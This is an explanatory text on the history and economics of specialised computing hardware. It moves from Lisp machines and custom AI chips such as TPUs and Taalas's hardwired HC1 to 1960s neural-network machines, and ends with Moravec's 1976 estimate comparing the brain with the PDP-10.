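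Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research, and in the 1970s researchers at MIT began building Lisp machines, computers designed to run it quickly. Companies such as Symbolics then sold them for tens of thousands of dollars each. In Lisp, an item's type (whether it is a whole number, a decimal or a list, for example) is often known only when the program runs, so an ordinary processor needs extra instructions to check it. A Lisp machine could run any program, but it stored each item's type in a label alongside it, and separate circuits checked the labels while the processor did the arithmetic.

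Symbolics started in 1980 and delivered the first computer of its own design about three years later. If that machine ran Lisp four times as fast as ordinary computers of 1980 for the same money (a guess, since the comparison varied greatly between programs), its advantage would have disappeared by the time customers received it. But Lisp machines sold well until about 1987, partly because programmers preferred their software tools to anything on ordinary workstations. By then, better compilers had helped cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun run Lisp fast enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993. Total sales of Lisp machines were only several thousand, so their makers had to recover the cost of each new design from far fewer customers than a manufacturer of ordinary processors had.

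Software was a problem for later chips too. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which first sold in large numbers in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. Thompson and Spanuth report that its makers discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program. They give a similar account of ClearSpeed, which designed highly parallel chips and shrank after three years of low sales.

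Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the exchange with Moravec, thought special hardware would keep coming back for harder tasks. By 1998, ordinary processors were fast enough to do the work of a telephone modem in software, and Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business. But faster internet connections already needed special circuits. A particular chip may lose its market quickly even if demand for special hardware continues.

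### Who pays for general-purpose progress

When customers stop buying ordinary processors, less money is available to improve those processors. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose purchases paid for still better processors. Thompson and Spanuth trace this cycle to 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom wanted a chip for a calculator. Intel instead designed a programmable chip that it could sell for many other uses. Intel later spent $183 billion on research and factories in one decade.

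Specialized products sometimes replace general-purpose ones. In 1917, a sewing machine with its own electric motor cost $35, about 28% of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a separate motor for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other appliances. Today almost every appliance has its own motor, from a 4-watt hand-held fan to a 1,400-watt blender. According to Thompson and Spanuth, specialized motors replaced the general-purpose motor because motors improved too slowly for one cheap design to suit every job. They expected slower progress to split the market for processors in the same way. Large users would get custom chips and a "fast lane" of rapid improvement, while applications with small markets, or with little to gain from special circuits, would be left with ordinary processors that hardly improved.

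Rising factory costs made this more likely. The published version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* puts the cost of a factory for the next generation of chips at $7 billion in 2017. Factory costs, including the development of new processes, had grown by 13% a year while the market grew by 5%. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016. If these trends had continued, the industry could have supported only one such company by some time between 2026 and 2032. Thompson and Spanuth used this projection to argue that manufacturers would have to slow down.

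Their argument works best for Intel, which designed processors and also built its own factories. It is weaker where many designers share a manufacturer. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals, so buyers of AI chips help pay for better transistors that designers of ordinary processors can also use. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, some of it from complete systems rather than chips, was $107.6 billion in the single quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, compared with $343 billion for the whole chip industry in all of 2016. People who need ordinary processors may still suffer if AI companies outbid them for factory space and memory.

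### Custom AI chips in 2026

Several of Nvidia's largest customers now design their own chips. Google is on the eighth generation of its TPU, and Amazon makes a chip called Trainium. According to *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026), Microsoft plans to deploy its Maia 300 on a large scale in 2027 and make it the main chip for running AI models in its products. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom have developed Jalapeño, which is also for running trained models.

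Makers seldom publish how many chips they produce or what each one costs, so computing power gives a better idea of volume. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* reports Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the computing power of the chips major makers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, had AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in the three months to August, less than a fifth of the $89 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the three months to July. Google's share of computing power was about two fifths of Nvidia's, so TPUs may well cost less per unit of computing power. But the revenues are only a rough guide, because Broadcom has other customers and Nvidia sells more of the complete system.

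Nvidia's profits give customers a reason to design their own chips even if they can't improve on its GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026), so only about a quarter of its revenue went on producing what it sold. For example, a customer that now pays $30,000 for a GPU might spend $1 billion on design and software, then make its own chips for a quarter of that price, or $7,500 each. These are round numbers rather than reported costs, and they leave out the profit of a partner such as Broadcom.

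| Speed relative to the GPU (*s*) | Saving per chip | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $22,500 | 44,000 |
| Half | $7,500 | 133,000 |
| A quarter | none | never |

These volumes are small for the largest buyers. In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced that they would add two million Nvidia GPUs to Amazon's data centres in 2027 and 2028, according to Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*. By the same calculation, smaller firms are usually better off buying GPUs. Kumari adds that faulty chips, scarce memory, software support and compatible data-centre equipment can all make a custom chip more expensive than planned.

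Amazon still wants so many GPUs, which suggests that a low production cost isn't enough for custom chips to replace them. In the quarter to October, Nvidia's sales to the largest data-centre operators, the customers most able to design their own chips, rose 71% from a year earlier to $60.1 billion. Its sales to other data-centre customers almost tripled to $47.5 billion.

Software is one reason, because programmers have spent years writing AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and moving that work to another chip costs money. Nvidia now benefits from the same kind of rewriting cost that kept most programmers away from GPUs before CUDA. Its rivals Google and Amazon are trying to reduce this cost with TorchTPU and TorchNeuron, which let their chips run programs written with PyTorch, a widely used set of AI programming tools. ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?*, which relays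 an article by the investment website The Motley Fool, says that TorchTPU needs only minimal changes to the code, but that the programs may run less well than on Nvidia's GPUs, which PyTorch's developers have optimised it for.

GPUs also suit a wider range of jobs. Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, said that TPUs could not replace GPUs for every job. A cloud company that rents chips to many customers needs chips that can run programs it has never seen, whereas Google can design a TPU around its own programs.

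Nvidia's new products also make custom chips hard to time. Vera Rubin, its latest system, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Suppose a customer spends two years designing a chip that offers twice the value of today's GPUs. If GPUs also double in value every two years, the chip will be no better than the GPUs available when it arrives. It may still be worth making because the customer avoids paying Nvidia's margin, but the customer will need a successor almost immediately and will have to pay the design cost again.

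Even a good chip design needs manufacturing capacity and memory. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and Tom's Hardware attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. These contracts help Nvidia keep delivering and may leave less memory for other companies.

Google and Amazon are now looking for buyers outside their own clouds, which would spread the cost of each design over more chips. According to Hardwareluxx, Google has signed a limited number of contracts for complete TPU systems and expects most of the revenue from them in 2027. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium for other companies' data centres at the end of 2027.

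## Hardware built for neural networks, from the perceptron to hardwired language models

The TPU and Trainium belong to a line of neural-network machines that began around 1960. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying inputs by parameters, also called *weights*, and adding the results. These machines have to store the weights, and engineers have tried using motors, copper plating, magnets, trapped electric charge, ordinary memory and, most recently, permanent circuits.

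### Motors, copper and magnets

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, first ran his *perceptron* as a program. In 1958 he showed reporters an IBM 704 computer that learned, after 50 tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the computer cost $2 million and that a machine built for the purpose would cost about $100,000.

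That machine was the Mark I Perceptron, which the laboratory demonstrated in 1960. A grid of 20 by 20 photocells sensed the picture. Wires on a plugboard connected each photocell, more or less at random, to as many as 40 of the machine's 512 *association units*, and a unit switched on if the sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold. The association units fed eight *response units*, which gave the answer. Only this last set of connections could learn. Each of its weights was a variable resistor, like a radio's volume knob, turned by an electric motor. When the machine gave a wrong answer, the motors turned the resistors of the active association units slightly in the direction that favored the correct answer.

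A resistor can multiply two numbers. By Ohm's law, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance, so if the voltage represents the input and the conductance represents the weight, the current represents their product. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so no separate adder is needed. The Mark I could have up to 16,000 connections between photocells and association units, and it summed the signals from all of them at once. The IBM 704 carried out about 40,000 simple instructions per second, so even at one instruction per connection, it would have needed at least 0.4 seconds for the same sums. The Mark I was much slower at learning, because learning depended on its motors.

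Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff at Stanford University replaced the motor with an electroplating cell. Their *memistor* of 1960 was a graphite rod in a bath of copper solution. A current through the bath plated copper onto the rod, which made it conduct better, and a reversed current removed the copper. Moving a memistor through its whole range took roughly ten seconds. The circuit read the weight with alternating current, which did not change the plating, and Widrow reported that the trained weights held for weeks. In the early 1960s the group built a machine called Madaline I with about 1,000 of these weights. Hoff later went to Intel, where he proposed the programmable chip that the company designed instead of Busicom's calculator circuits.

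The largest of these early machines was MINOS II, which Charles Rosen, Alfred Brain and their colleagues built at the Stanford Research Institute by about 1963. It had some 6,600 weights, each stored as the partial magnetisation of a small core. An electrical pulse raised or lowered the magnetisation by a step, and a weak high-frequency current could read it without changing it. This removed the need for moving parts or chemicals. The group used the machine to recognise military map symbols and later worked on hand-printed letters.

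The institute also had an SDS 910, a small commercial computer that first appeared in 1962 and took 16 microseconds to add two numbers. Inputs to MINOS II were either on or off, so a program could do the same work with 6,600 additions and no multiplication. This would have taken about a tenth of a second, plus the time to fetch the numbers. The program was far slower than a circuit that adds everything at once, but fast enough for research on single letters. A researcher could also change the size of the network or the learning rule by editing the program. Later in the 1960s, the group did more and more of its experiments with simulated learning machines.

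### Neural chips around 1990

Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, after researchers showed how to train several layers of weights with the backward pass described earlier. Chip designers now measured speed in *connections per second*, where one connection is one multiplication and one addition.

Like the Mark I, Intel's ETANN of 1989 added up currents in wires. It had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 weights, and it stored each weight as electric charge on insulated parts of transistors, which held the charge for years without power. Intel claimed about 2 billion connections per second. The weights were accurate to only about six bits, and no two chips behaved quite the same. Users therefore trained a network on an ordinary computer, loaded the weights onto the chip, and then corrected them further based on that chip's output.

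ANNA, a chip from Bell Laboratories, calculated with analogue currents, but its inputs and outputs were digital. It held 4,096 six-bit weights as charge on capacitors, and because this charge leaked away, the chip had to keep restoring it from a digital copy. In 1991, Bernhard Boser and colleagues reported that ANNA could run a network with more than 130,000 connections for reading handwritten digits in about a millisecond. The network could have far more connections than the chip had weights because it applied the same small set of weights at many places in the image. The error rate on the chip was about 5%, practically the same as in a simulation with 32-bit numbers.

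CNAPS, from the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions, was entirely digital. Each chip used 64 simple processors that all followed the same instruction, and each processor had four kilobytes of memory for weights. CNAPS was programmable, and it could train networks as well as run them. The chip was very large for its time, so the company put 80 processors on it and used the best 64. In a simulation of the hardware, eight chips together processed 9.6 billion connections per second when running a network and 2.3 billion when training one.

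In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a digit-reading network on an ordinary workstation, a Sun-4/260. The network had about 65,000 connections, and training went through 7,291 images 23 times. Counting the backward pass, the workstation processed about 33 billion connections in three days, or about 125,000 per second. The team also ran the trained network on a signal-processing chip, a processor for sound and similar data, where it read about 30 digits per second.

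| Hardware | Connections per second | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation, 1989 | 0.13 million | training a real network |
| Signal-processing chip, 1989 | 2 million | running a real network |
| ANNA, 1991 | about 130 million | running a real network |
| ETANN, 1989 | 2 billion | maker's peak |
| Eight CNAPS chips, 1991 | 9.6 billion | simulation |

The figures in the last two rows overstate the special chips' speed in practice, since real jobs seldom reach the peak. Even so, ANNA ran a real network about 65 times faster than a programmable chip designed for similar arithmetic. A gain of that size should have kept it ahead for most of the 1990s. Even a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 could process at most about 1 billion connections per second with its floating-point SIMD instructions, half of ETANN's peak.

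The chips disappeared long before that, mainly because few people needed the speed. A trained network the size of ETANN has about 10,000 weights, and a workstation that processed a million connections per second could run it 100 times a second. This was fast enough for most uses, just as a BASIC program was fast enough for *Breakout*. Bigger networks would have needed the extra speed, but they did not fit on ETANN.

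Other parts of a job also limited how much a neural chip could help. LeCun's team found that their system, which could classify 30 digits per second, read only about ten per second from a camera, because it first had to find each digit and scale it to a standard size. This preparation took about a fifteenth of a second, so even with an infinitely fast neural chip the system would have read only about 15 digits per second. Training, which took three days, was a further problem because ANNA and ETANN did not calculate the changes to their own weights.

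During the 1990s, other machine learning methods that ran well on ordinary computers often matched neural networks, and the market for neural network hardware stayed small. Intel gave up ETANN in the mid-1990s. Adaptive Solutions could put its chips to other uses because they were programmable, and it sold a board that used them to speed up the image editor Photoshop.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google calculated that if people spoke to its search engine for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised the speech on ordinary processors, it would have to double the size of its data centres. So the company had the demand and the volume that the makers of neural chips had lacked. Its engineers designed the first TPU and put it to work within 15 months, in 2015. Norman Jouppi and more than 70 colleagues described it in a 2017 paper.

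The core of the chip is a 256-by-256 systolic array, the kind of grid described earlier. A two-by-two grid shows the timing. Suppose the upper units hold the weights 1 and 2, the lower units hold 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The outputs should be 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34.

| Tick | Upper left (1) | Upper right (2) | Lower left (3) | Lower right (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
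| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | next example | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | next example | next example | next example | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |

The 5 enters the upper row at the first tick and moves right at the second. The 6 enters the lower row one tick later, so that it meets the running total coming down from above. The second example follows right behind the first, and after a few ticks every unit is busy. No unit has to look up an address or write an intermediate result to memory. The real array also loads the next set of weights in the background while it uses the current one.

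At 700 million clock cycles per second, 65,536 units could perform about 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. The units were small enough to fit that many on one chip because they worked with 8-bit whole numbers. To convert a weight, a programmer chooses a scale, such as 127 for 1.0, and rounds to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.40 becomes 51, which stands for 0.402. The chip multiplied these numbers exactly and added the products in 32 bits, so only the conversion lost accuracy. Rounding errors of this size rarely change a trained network's output. Training often needs adjustments so small that they would round to zero, so Google trained its networks on other hardware with floating-point numbers.

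Jouppi and his colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google's data centres used at the time. They ran six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's workload. These are the results for three of them:

| Type of network | Speed relative to the processor | Speed relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (each unit takes input from the whole previous layer) | 41 times | 17 times |
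| Recurrent (reads a sequence step by step) | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| Convolutional (applies the same weights across an image) | 40 times | 25 times |

The TPU ran the six neural networks 29 times as fast as the processor and 15 times as fast as the GPU, on an average weighted by how much Google used each network. It also did 25 to 83 times as much work per joule as the other two chips, not counting the energy used by the server that controlled it.

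Part of this gain came from a time limit. Users were waiting for answers, so Google wanted nearly all of them within about seven milliseconds. A processor or GPU works best with a large *batch* of requests, because it can fetch a weight once and use it for the whole batch, but a large batch takes longer. On one of the fully connected networks, the limit held the processor and the GPU to about 40% of their best speed and the TPU to 80%.

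The result also depended on the choice of GPU, because the K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. When the paper came out, Nvidia replied that its 2016 P40 GPU, which did have it, could handle twice as many requests as the TPU while answering each within ten milliseconds. The TPU still did more work per joule, since it drew up to 75 watts and the P40 up to 250, but it had lost most of its lead in speed about a year after Google started using it.

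The first TPU also had far too little memory bandwidth. It could fetch 34 billion bytes per second, and each weight took up one byte. With a batch of 200 requests, a fully connected network used every weight 200 times, for two operations each time:

34 billion × 200 × 2 = 13.6 trillion operations per second

The measured speed was 12.3 trillion operations per second, less than a seventh of what the array could do. The recurrent network in the table had a batch of 64 and reached 3.7 trillion. Jouppi and his colleagues estimated that the faster memory chips used on GPUs would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

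Later TPUs had much faster memory. The second generation, in 2017, worked with 16-bit floating-point numbers, and from then on TPUs could also train networks. Ironwood, the seventh generation, came out in 2025. It performs about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 50 times as many as the first TPU, and its memory supplies 7.4 trillion bytes per second, more than 200 times as many. Google can connect up to 9,216 of these chips into one machine. In 2026, Google split the eighth generation into one chip for training and another for inference.

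### A language model fixed in the chip

A TPU can run a different network as soon as its owner loads new weights. Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, gave up this flexibility. In February 2026 it presented HC1, a chip that contains one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), TSMC made the chip in its 6-nanometre process, with both the weights and the data path built into the transistors.

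Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. He also claims that it costs a twentieth as much to build as the best competing systems and uses a tenth of the power. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives speeds on the same model of about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq, another maker of inference chips. Outsiders can check HC1's speed through Taalas's public demonstration, but the cost and power figures come from the company itself.

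HC1 is so fast for each user because it never has to fetch the weights. Even at three bits each, the 8 billion weights fill 3 gigabytes. To match HC1 for one user, a conventional chip would have to read them all 17,000 times per second, once per token. That is 51 trillion bytes per second, over six times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 GPU. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes only about 270 trillion operations per second, well within a modern GPU's peak.

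Using such small weights lost some accuracy, because a 3-bit weight can have only eight different values. Bajic says that HC1 combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights and that its answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Taalas planned to use a standard 4-bit format and a much larger model in its second generation.

### One user or many

The 17,000 tokens per second are for one user, but the total across all users usually matters more to a data centre. A GPU can read the weights once and use them for a whole batch of conversations. If it serves 200 people at 100 tokens per second each, it produces 20,000 tokens per second in total, more than a chip that gives 17,000 to one person at a time. Bajic's post gives only the speed per user. HC1 is clearly better for somebody waiting for one long answer, but that does not mean it produces ten times as many tokens in total.

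Serving many users also takes memory that can be rewritten. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores intermediate results, called the *KV cache*, for every token of the conversation so far. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. Taalas's speed test used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which at that rate comes to about 260 megabytes per user by the end. Hardwiring the weights doesn't reduce this, because every conversation is different.

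The same confusion of speeds appears in the most detailed published design for hardwiring a large model. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) modelled a 16-chip machine for GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They laid out the main circuits with industrial design software but did not build the machine. It would produce 249,960 tokens per second, which they describe as 5,555 times as many as an Nvidia H100 GPU and 85 times as many as a Cerebras system.

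That total covers up to 216 conversations at once, so each would get about 1,160 tokens per second. The factor of 85 implies that the Cerebras system produced about 2,900. Liu and colleagues measured it through the company's public cloud service, where a customer sees the speed of their own requests, not the total for all users. The Cerebras system may well be faster than the hardwired machine for a single user. The factor of 5,555 implies 45 tokens per second for the H100, but GPUs that serve many users with a model of this size often produce thousands. A comparison between fully loaded machines would probably reduce that gain to a factor of a few hundred or less. The claim that the machine would do 8.57 times as much work for the money as a group of H100s, with new weights every year, is doubtful for the same reason.

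### The cost of hardwiring a large model

A chip can only be about as large as the area a lithography machine exposes at once, a little over 800 square millimetres, so bigger models need several chips. At HC1's density of 8 billion parameters per chip, a model with a trillion parameters would need 125. A bigger model can run on GPUs by using more of the same chip, but each chip of a hardwired model holds different weights and needs its own masks.

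Liu and colleagues calculated that a straightforward design for GPT-oss 120B, with a small multiplying circuit for each weight, would take up 176,000 square millimetres. It would have to be split among more than 200 different chips, each needing its own set of masks at about $30 million, so the masks alone would cost over $6 billion.

Their alternative puts the weights into the wiring. GPT-oss 120B has 4-bit weights, so there are only 16 possible values. Instead of multiplying each input by its weight, the circuit first adds up all the inputs that share a weight and then multiplies once. For example, with inputs 5, 3, 2 and 7 and weights 2, −1, 2 and −1:

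5 × 2 + 3 × (−1) + 2 × 2 + 7 × (−1) = 2 × (5 + 2) − 1 × (3 + 7) = 4

A neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs, and the trick reduces the number of multiplications from one per input to 16. Neurons then differ only in which input goes to which of the 16 groups, and a wire can determine that. The transistors are the same on every chip. Only 10 of the 70 masks differ, and these print upper layers of wiring, which are coarser and cheaper to make.

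| Design for GPT-oss 120B | Estimated cost of masks |
|---|---|
| A circuit for each weight, over 200 different chips | over $6 billion |
| Weights in the wiring, 16 chips with separate masks | $480 million |
| Weights in the wiring, most masks shared | $65 million |
| New weights for the same design | $37 million |

Including engineering and other one-off expenses, Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each update. One such machine, running continuously, would produce about 7.9 trillion tokens in a year. If the company built only one and replaced the model after a year, the first version's one-off cost would come to about $23 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents if it were spread over 100 machines. A hardwired model of this size therefore makes sense only for a company sure of enormous demand for it.

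Other designs are meant for phones and similar devices, where the model has to be small anyway. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the weights in *read-only memory* (ROM), whose contents cannot change after manufacture. A ROM cell can be much smaller than a cell of rewritable memory on the same chip. The design would hold a Llama model with 3 billion parameters at four bits each, or one with 8 billion at two bits, and produce over 20,000 tokens per second.

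In *BitROM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) go further and allow only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so multiplying means subtracting, skipping or adding. They store two weights in one transistor. They say that earlier designs of this type would have needed more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, which is well over 100 of the largest chips. The saving comes partly from the model, since developers normally have to train a network from the start to use only these three values.

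*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes using older manufacturing processes to make "Neural Cartridges", named after the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s. A wafer of 28- or 40-nanometre chips costs $3,000 to $5,000, compared with $15,000 or more for a wafer made with the newest processes. But a 28-nanometre wafer holds only about a tenth as many transistors as a 5-nanometre one, so each transistor costs more. As with Bitcoin chips, the older process saves money mainly when few chips are made.

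### What the owner can still change

HC1's model cannot be changed by a software update. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report, calls this a substantial limitation, because a different model requires a new chip. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a model it has never seen into hardware. A conventional ASIC took roughly two years in the 2000s. But AI companies often release new models several times a year, so even a chip made in two months could soon contain an outdated model.

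The owner can set how much text HC1 takes into account at once, and can adjust the model's behaviour with *low-rank adapters*, or LoRAs. *TOM* (2026), another design with weights in read-only memory, explains why the two fit together so well: an adapter leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small correction beside them. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, the adapted layer calculates

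*Wx* + *A*(*Bx*)

where *A* and *B* are two much smaller tables. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. If *A* is 4,096 by 16 and *B* is 16 by 4,096, they have 131,072 weights between them, less than 1% as many. The chip keeps these in rewritable memory. An adapter can teach a model a specialised task or a different style, but it can't turn an 8-billion-parameter model into a much more capable one. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) accordingly still counts the restriction to one model as the chip's main drawback.

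Taalas spent $30 million and had a team of 24 people working on this first product, according to Bajic. On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026), Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced a definitive agreement to buy the company. AMD completed the purchase on 17 November, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The report cites AMD's quarterly report for the price of about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD wants to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs but has not said in which products. Hardwired chips would likely run the most popular models, and the GPUs would run everything else.

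### A frozen model on older hardware

HC1 shows that a trained language model can be built as a strictly fixed-function machine and answer questions on almost any subject with no changeable weights. Anyone who wanted to run such a model on old hardware would therefore not have been limited to the programmable computers of the time.

At four bits each, for example, GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights would fill about 360 ROM chips of 16 megabits. Consumers were already buying that much ROM in 1992, when *Street Fighter II* for the Super Nintendo came on 16 megabits and cost about $70 in the United States, so 360 chips should have cost less than $25,000. If each chip delivered 16 bits every 150 nanoseconds, together they could supply the whole model in 0.16 seconds, enough for about six tokens per second. That speed would require about 9.5 billion connections per second, almost exactly what Adaptive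 Solutions expected from eight CNAPS chips.

The estimate leaves out some difficulties. The CNAPS chips could not have taken in weights nearly that fast, so an engineer would have had to put simpler arithmetic circuits next to the ROMs. The machine would also have needed about 40 megabytes of ordinary memory for the intermediate results of a 256-token text. Still, a machine for running GPT-2 looks technically feasible by about 1992, at a price a university department could have paid.

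But the contents of those ROMs would have had to come from training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Producing one token takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so HC1 would have to run at full speed for 84 years to do as much arithmetic as the training did. HC1 also could not have done the training, because training repeatedly changes the weights.

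Special hardware can still help with training, as CNAPS and the later TPUs did, if it fixes the pattern of the arithmetic and leaves the weights in rewritable memory. It then has to read and write those weights throughout the run, so it loses HC1's main speed advantage.

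## Dating human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain

Nobody knows how much arithmetic a human-level system would need, but one can estimate how much the brain does and look up the year in which computers could do as much. Hans Moravec, who later rated the speed of Deep Blue's chips, made such an estimate in 1976 as a graduate student at Stanford University's AI laboratory.

### A brain measured in PDP-10s

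*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in American AI research at the time. The PDP-10 carried out up to a million instructions per second and cost about half a million dollars when new.

Moravec started with vision because biologists had worked out what the first layers of neurons behind the eye do. Each layer applies one simple operation to the whole image, such as subtracting the local average from every point so that edges stand out. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, so he treated the image as a million points. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as one of these layers, so he assumed a thousand operations per image. At ten images per second, that makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second.

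A carefully written PDP-10 program needed ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million points would take 16 times as long, or 160 seconds. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

A program could save time by skipping some operations in parts of the picture, so Moravec allowed roughly a factor of ten and rounded the answer down to 100,000 PDP-10s. The least certain number is the thousand operations, which depends on the assumption that the deeper layers work much like the first few.

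His second estimate covered the whole brain and used a measure he called compute power:

compute power = log₂(*N*) / *t*

Here *N* is the number of equally likely states the machine could enter next, and *t* is the time it takes to change state. The result is in bits per second. A machine whose next state is completely predictable scores zero.

In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ places in memory. That makes 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 bits per instruction and 27 million bits per second. But a program often gives the same result if some of its instructions run in a different order. Moravec subtracted 18.5 million bits for all the possible orders of a million instructions, which left 8.5 million. Allowing for data from a disk, he put the PDP-10 at no more than 10⁷ bits per second.

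Moravec assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to change once per millisecond, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. By this estimate, the brain was four million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a ratio he called "about a million".

### Forty rewired machines

Moravec blamed much of this gap on the cost of running programs. He supposed that the PDP-10's processor contained 100,000 devices, each able to change state in 100 nanoseconds. If somebody rewired them for each new task, they could reach

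10⁵ bits / 10⁻⁷ seconds = 10¹² bits per second

By this measure, forty rewired PDP-10s would equal a brain. At their original price, they would have cost $20 million, as much as two of the largest scientific computers of the 1970s. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised in 1978) suggests that the parts of "perhaps only one" PDP-10 might be enough for the visual system.

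The calculation is misleading because it counts every change of state, useful or not. A box of 100,000 switches flipping at random would also be rated at 10¹² bits per second, even though it would compute nothing. The brain's figure has the same flaw, since it assumes that every neuron could be doing something new and useful every millisecond.

Counting additions gives a more realistic estimate of what rewiring could achieve. An adder for the PDP-10's 36-bit numbers takes roughly 1,000 transistors, so 100,000 devices would make about 100 adders. One addition takes perhaps 10 to 40 switching times, because a carry may have to pass from one end of the number to the other. If each addition takes 1 to 4 microseconds, the adders would together perform 25 to 100 million additions per second. That is 25 to 100 times the PDP-10's instruction rate, which is far below the 100,000-fold gain in bits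 per second but close to the gains engineers have measured in special-purpose machines. Matching the visual system would then take 1,000 to 4,000 rewired PDP-10s instead of one.

Rewiring also adds no memory. Each PDP-10 held about 9.4 million bits, so forty would hold 47 megabytes. Moravec thought that a machine equal to the brain would need a trillion bits. In the memory chips of 1975, which cost about a tenth of a cent per bit, that much storage would have cost $1 billion, or fifty times the price of the forty computers. (He had slower and cheaper storage in mind.)

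Above all, nobody knew how to wire the machine. Biologists understood the first few layers of the visual system but almost nothing about how people reason or use language. Moravec acknowledged that designing a circuit takes much longer than writing a program that does the same job, so he preferred to link many ordinary processors and program them.

### A million dollars in ten years

The processor Moravec had in mind was the LSI-11, a small computer that sold for under $500 in large quantities. With another $500 of memory, he considered it only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. He estimated that a million of these machines would match the brain, at a cost of $1 billion. He expected prices to fall by a factor of 100 over the next five years and by another factor of ten over the five after that. By 1986, a million dollars would buy enough computing power for human-level AI.

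John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory, answered Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would lead to human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, and he thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough. He also rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them.

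McCarthy had a good argument for this. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one large picture on a PDP-10 would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, for a total of 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model, the same job would take about nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force method that worked could have demonstrated it on one picture, however slowly.

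But slow computers make it harder to find a method. Moravec was trying to steer a vehicle through obstacles with a television camera, and his program took several minutes to process each picture. He often had to process dozens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, which took hours. Some of his ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so testing them would have taken days or weeks. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

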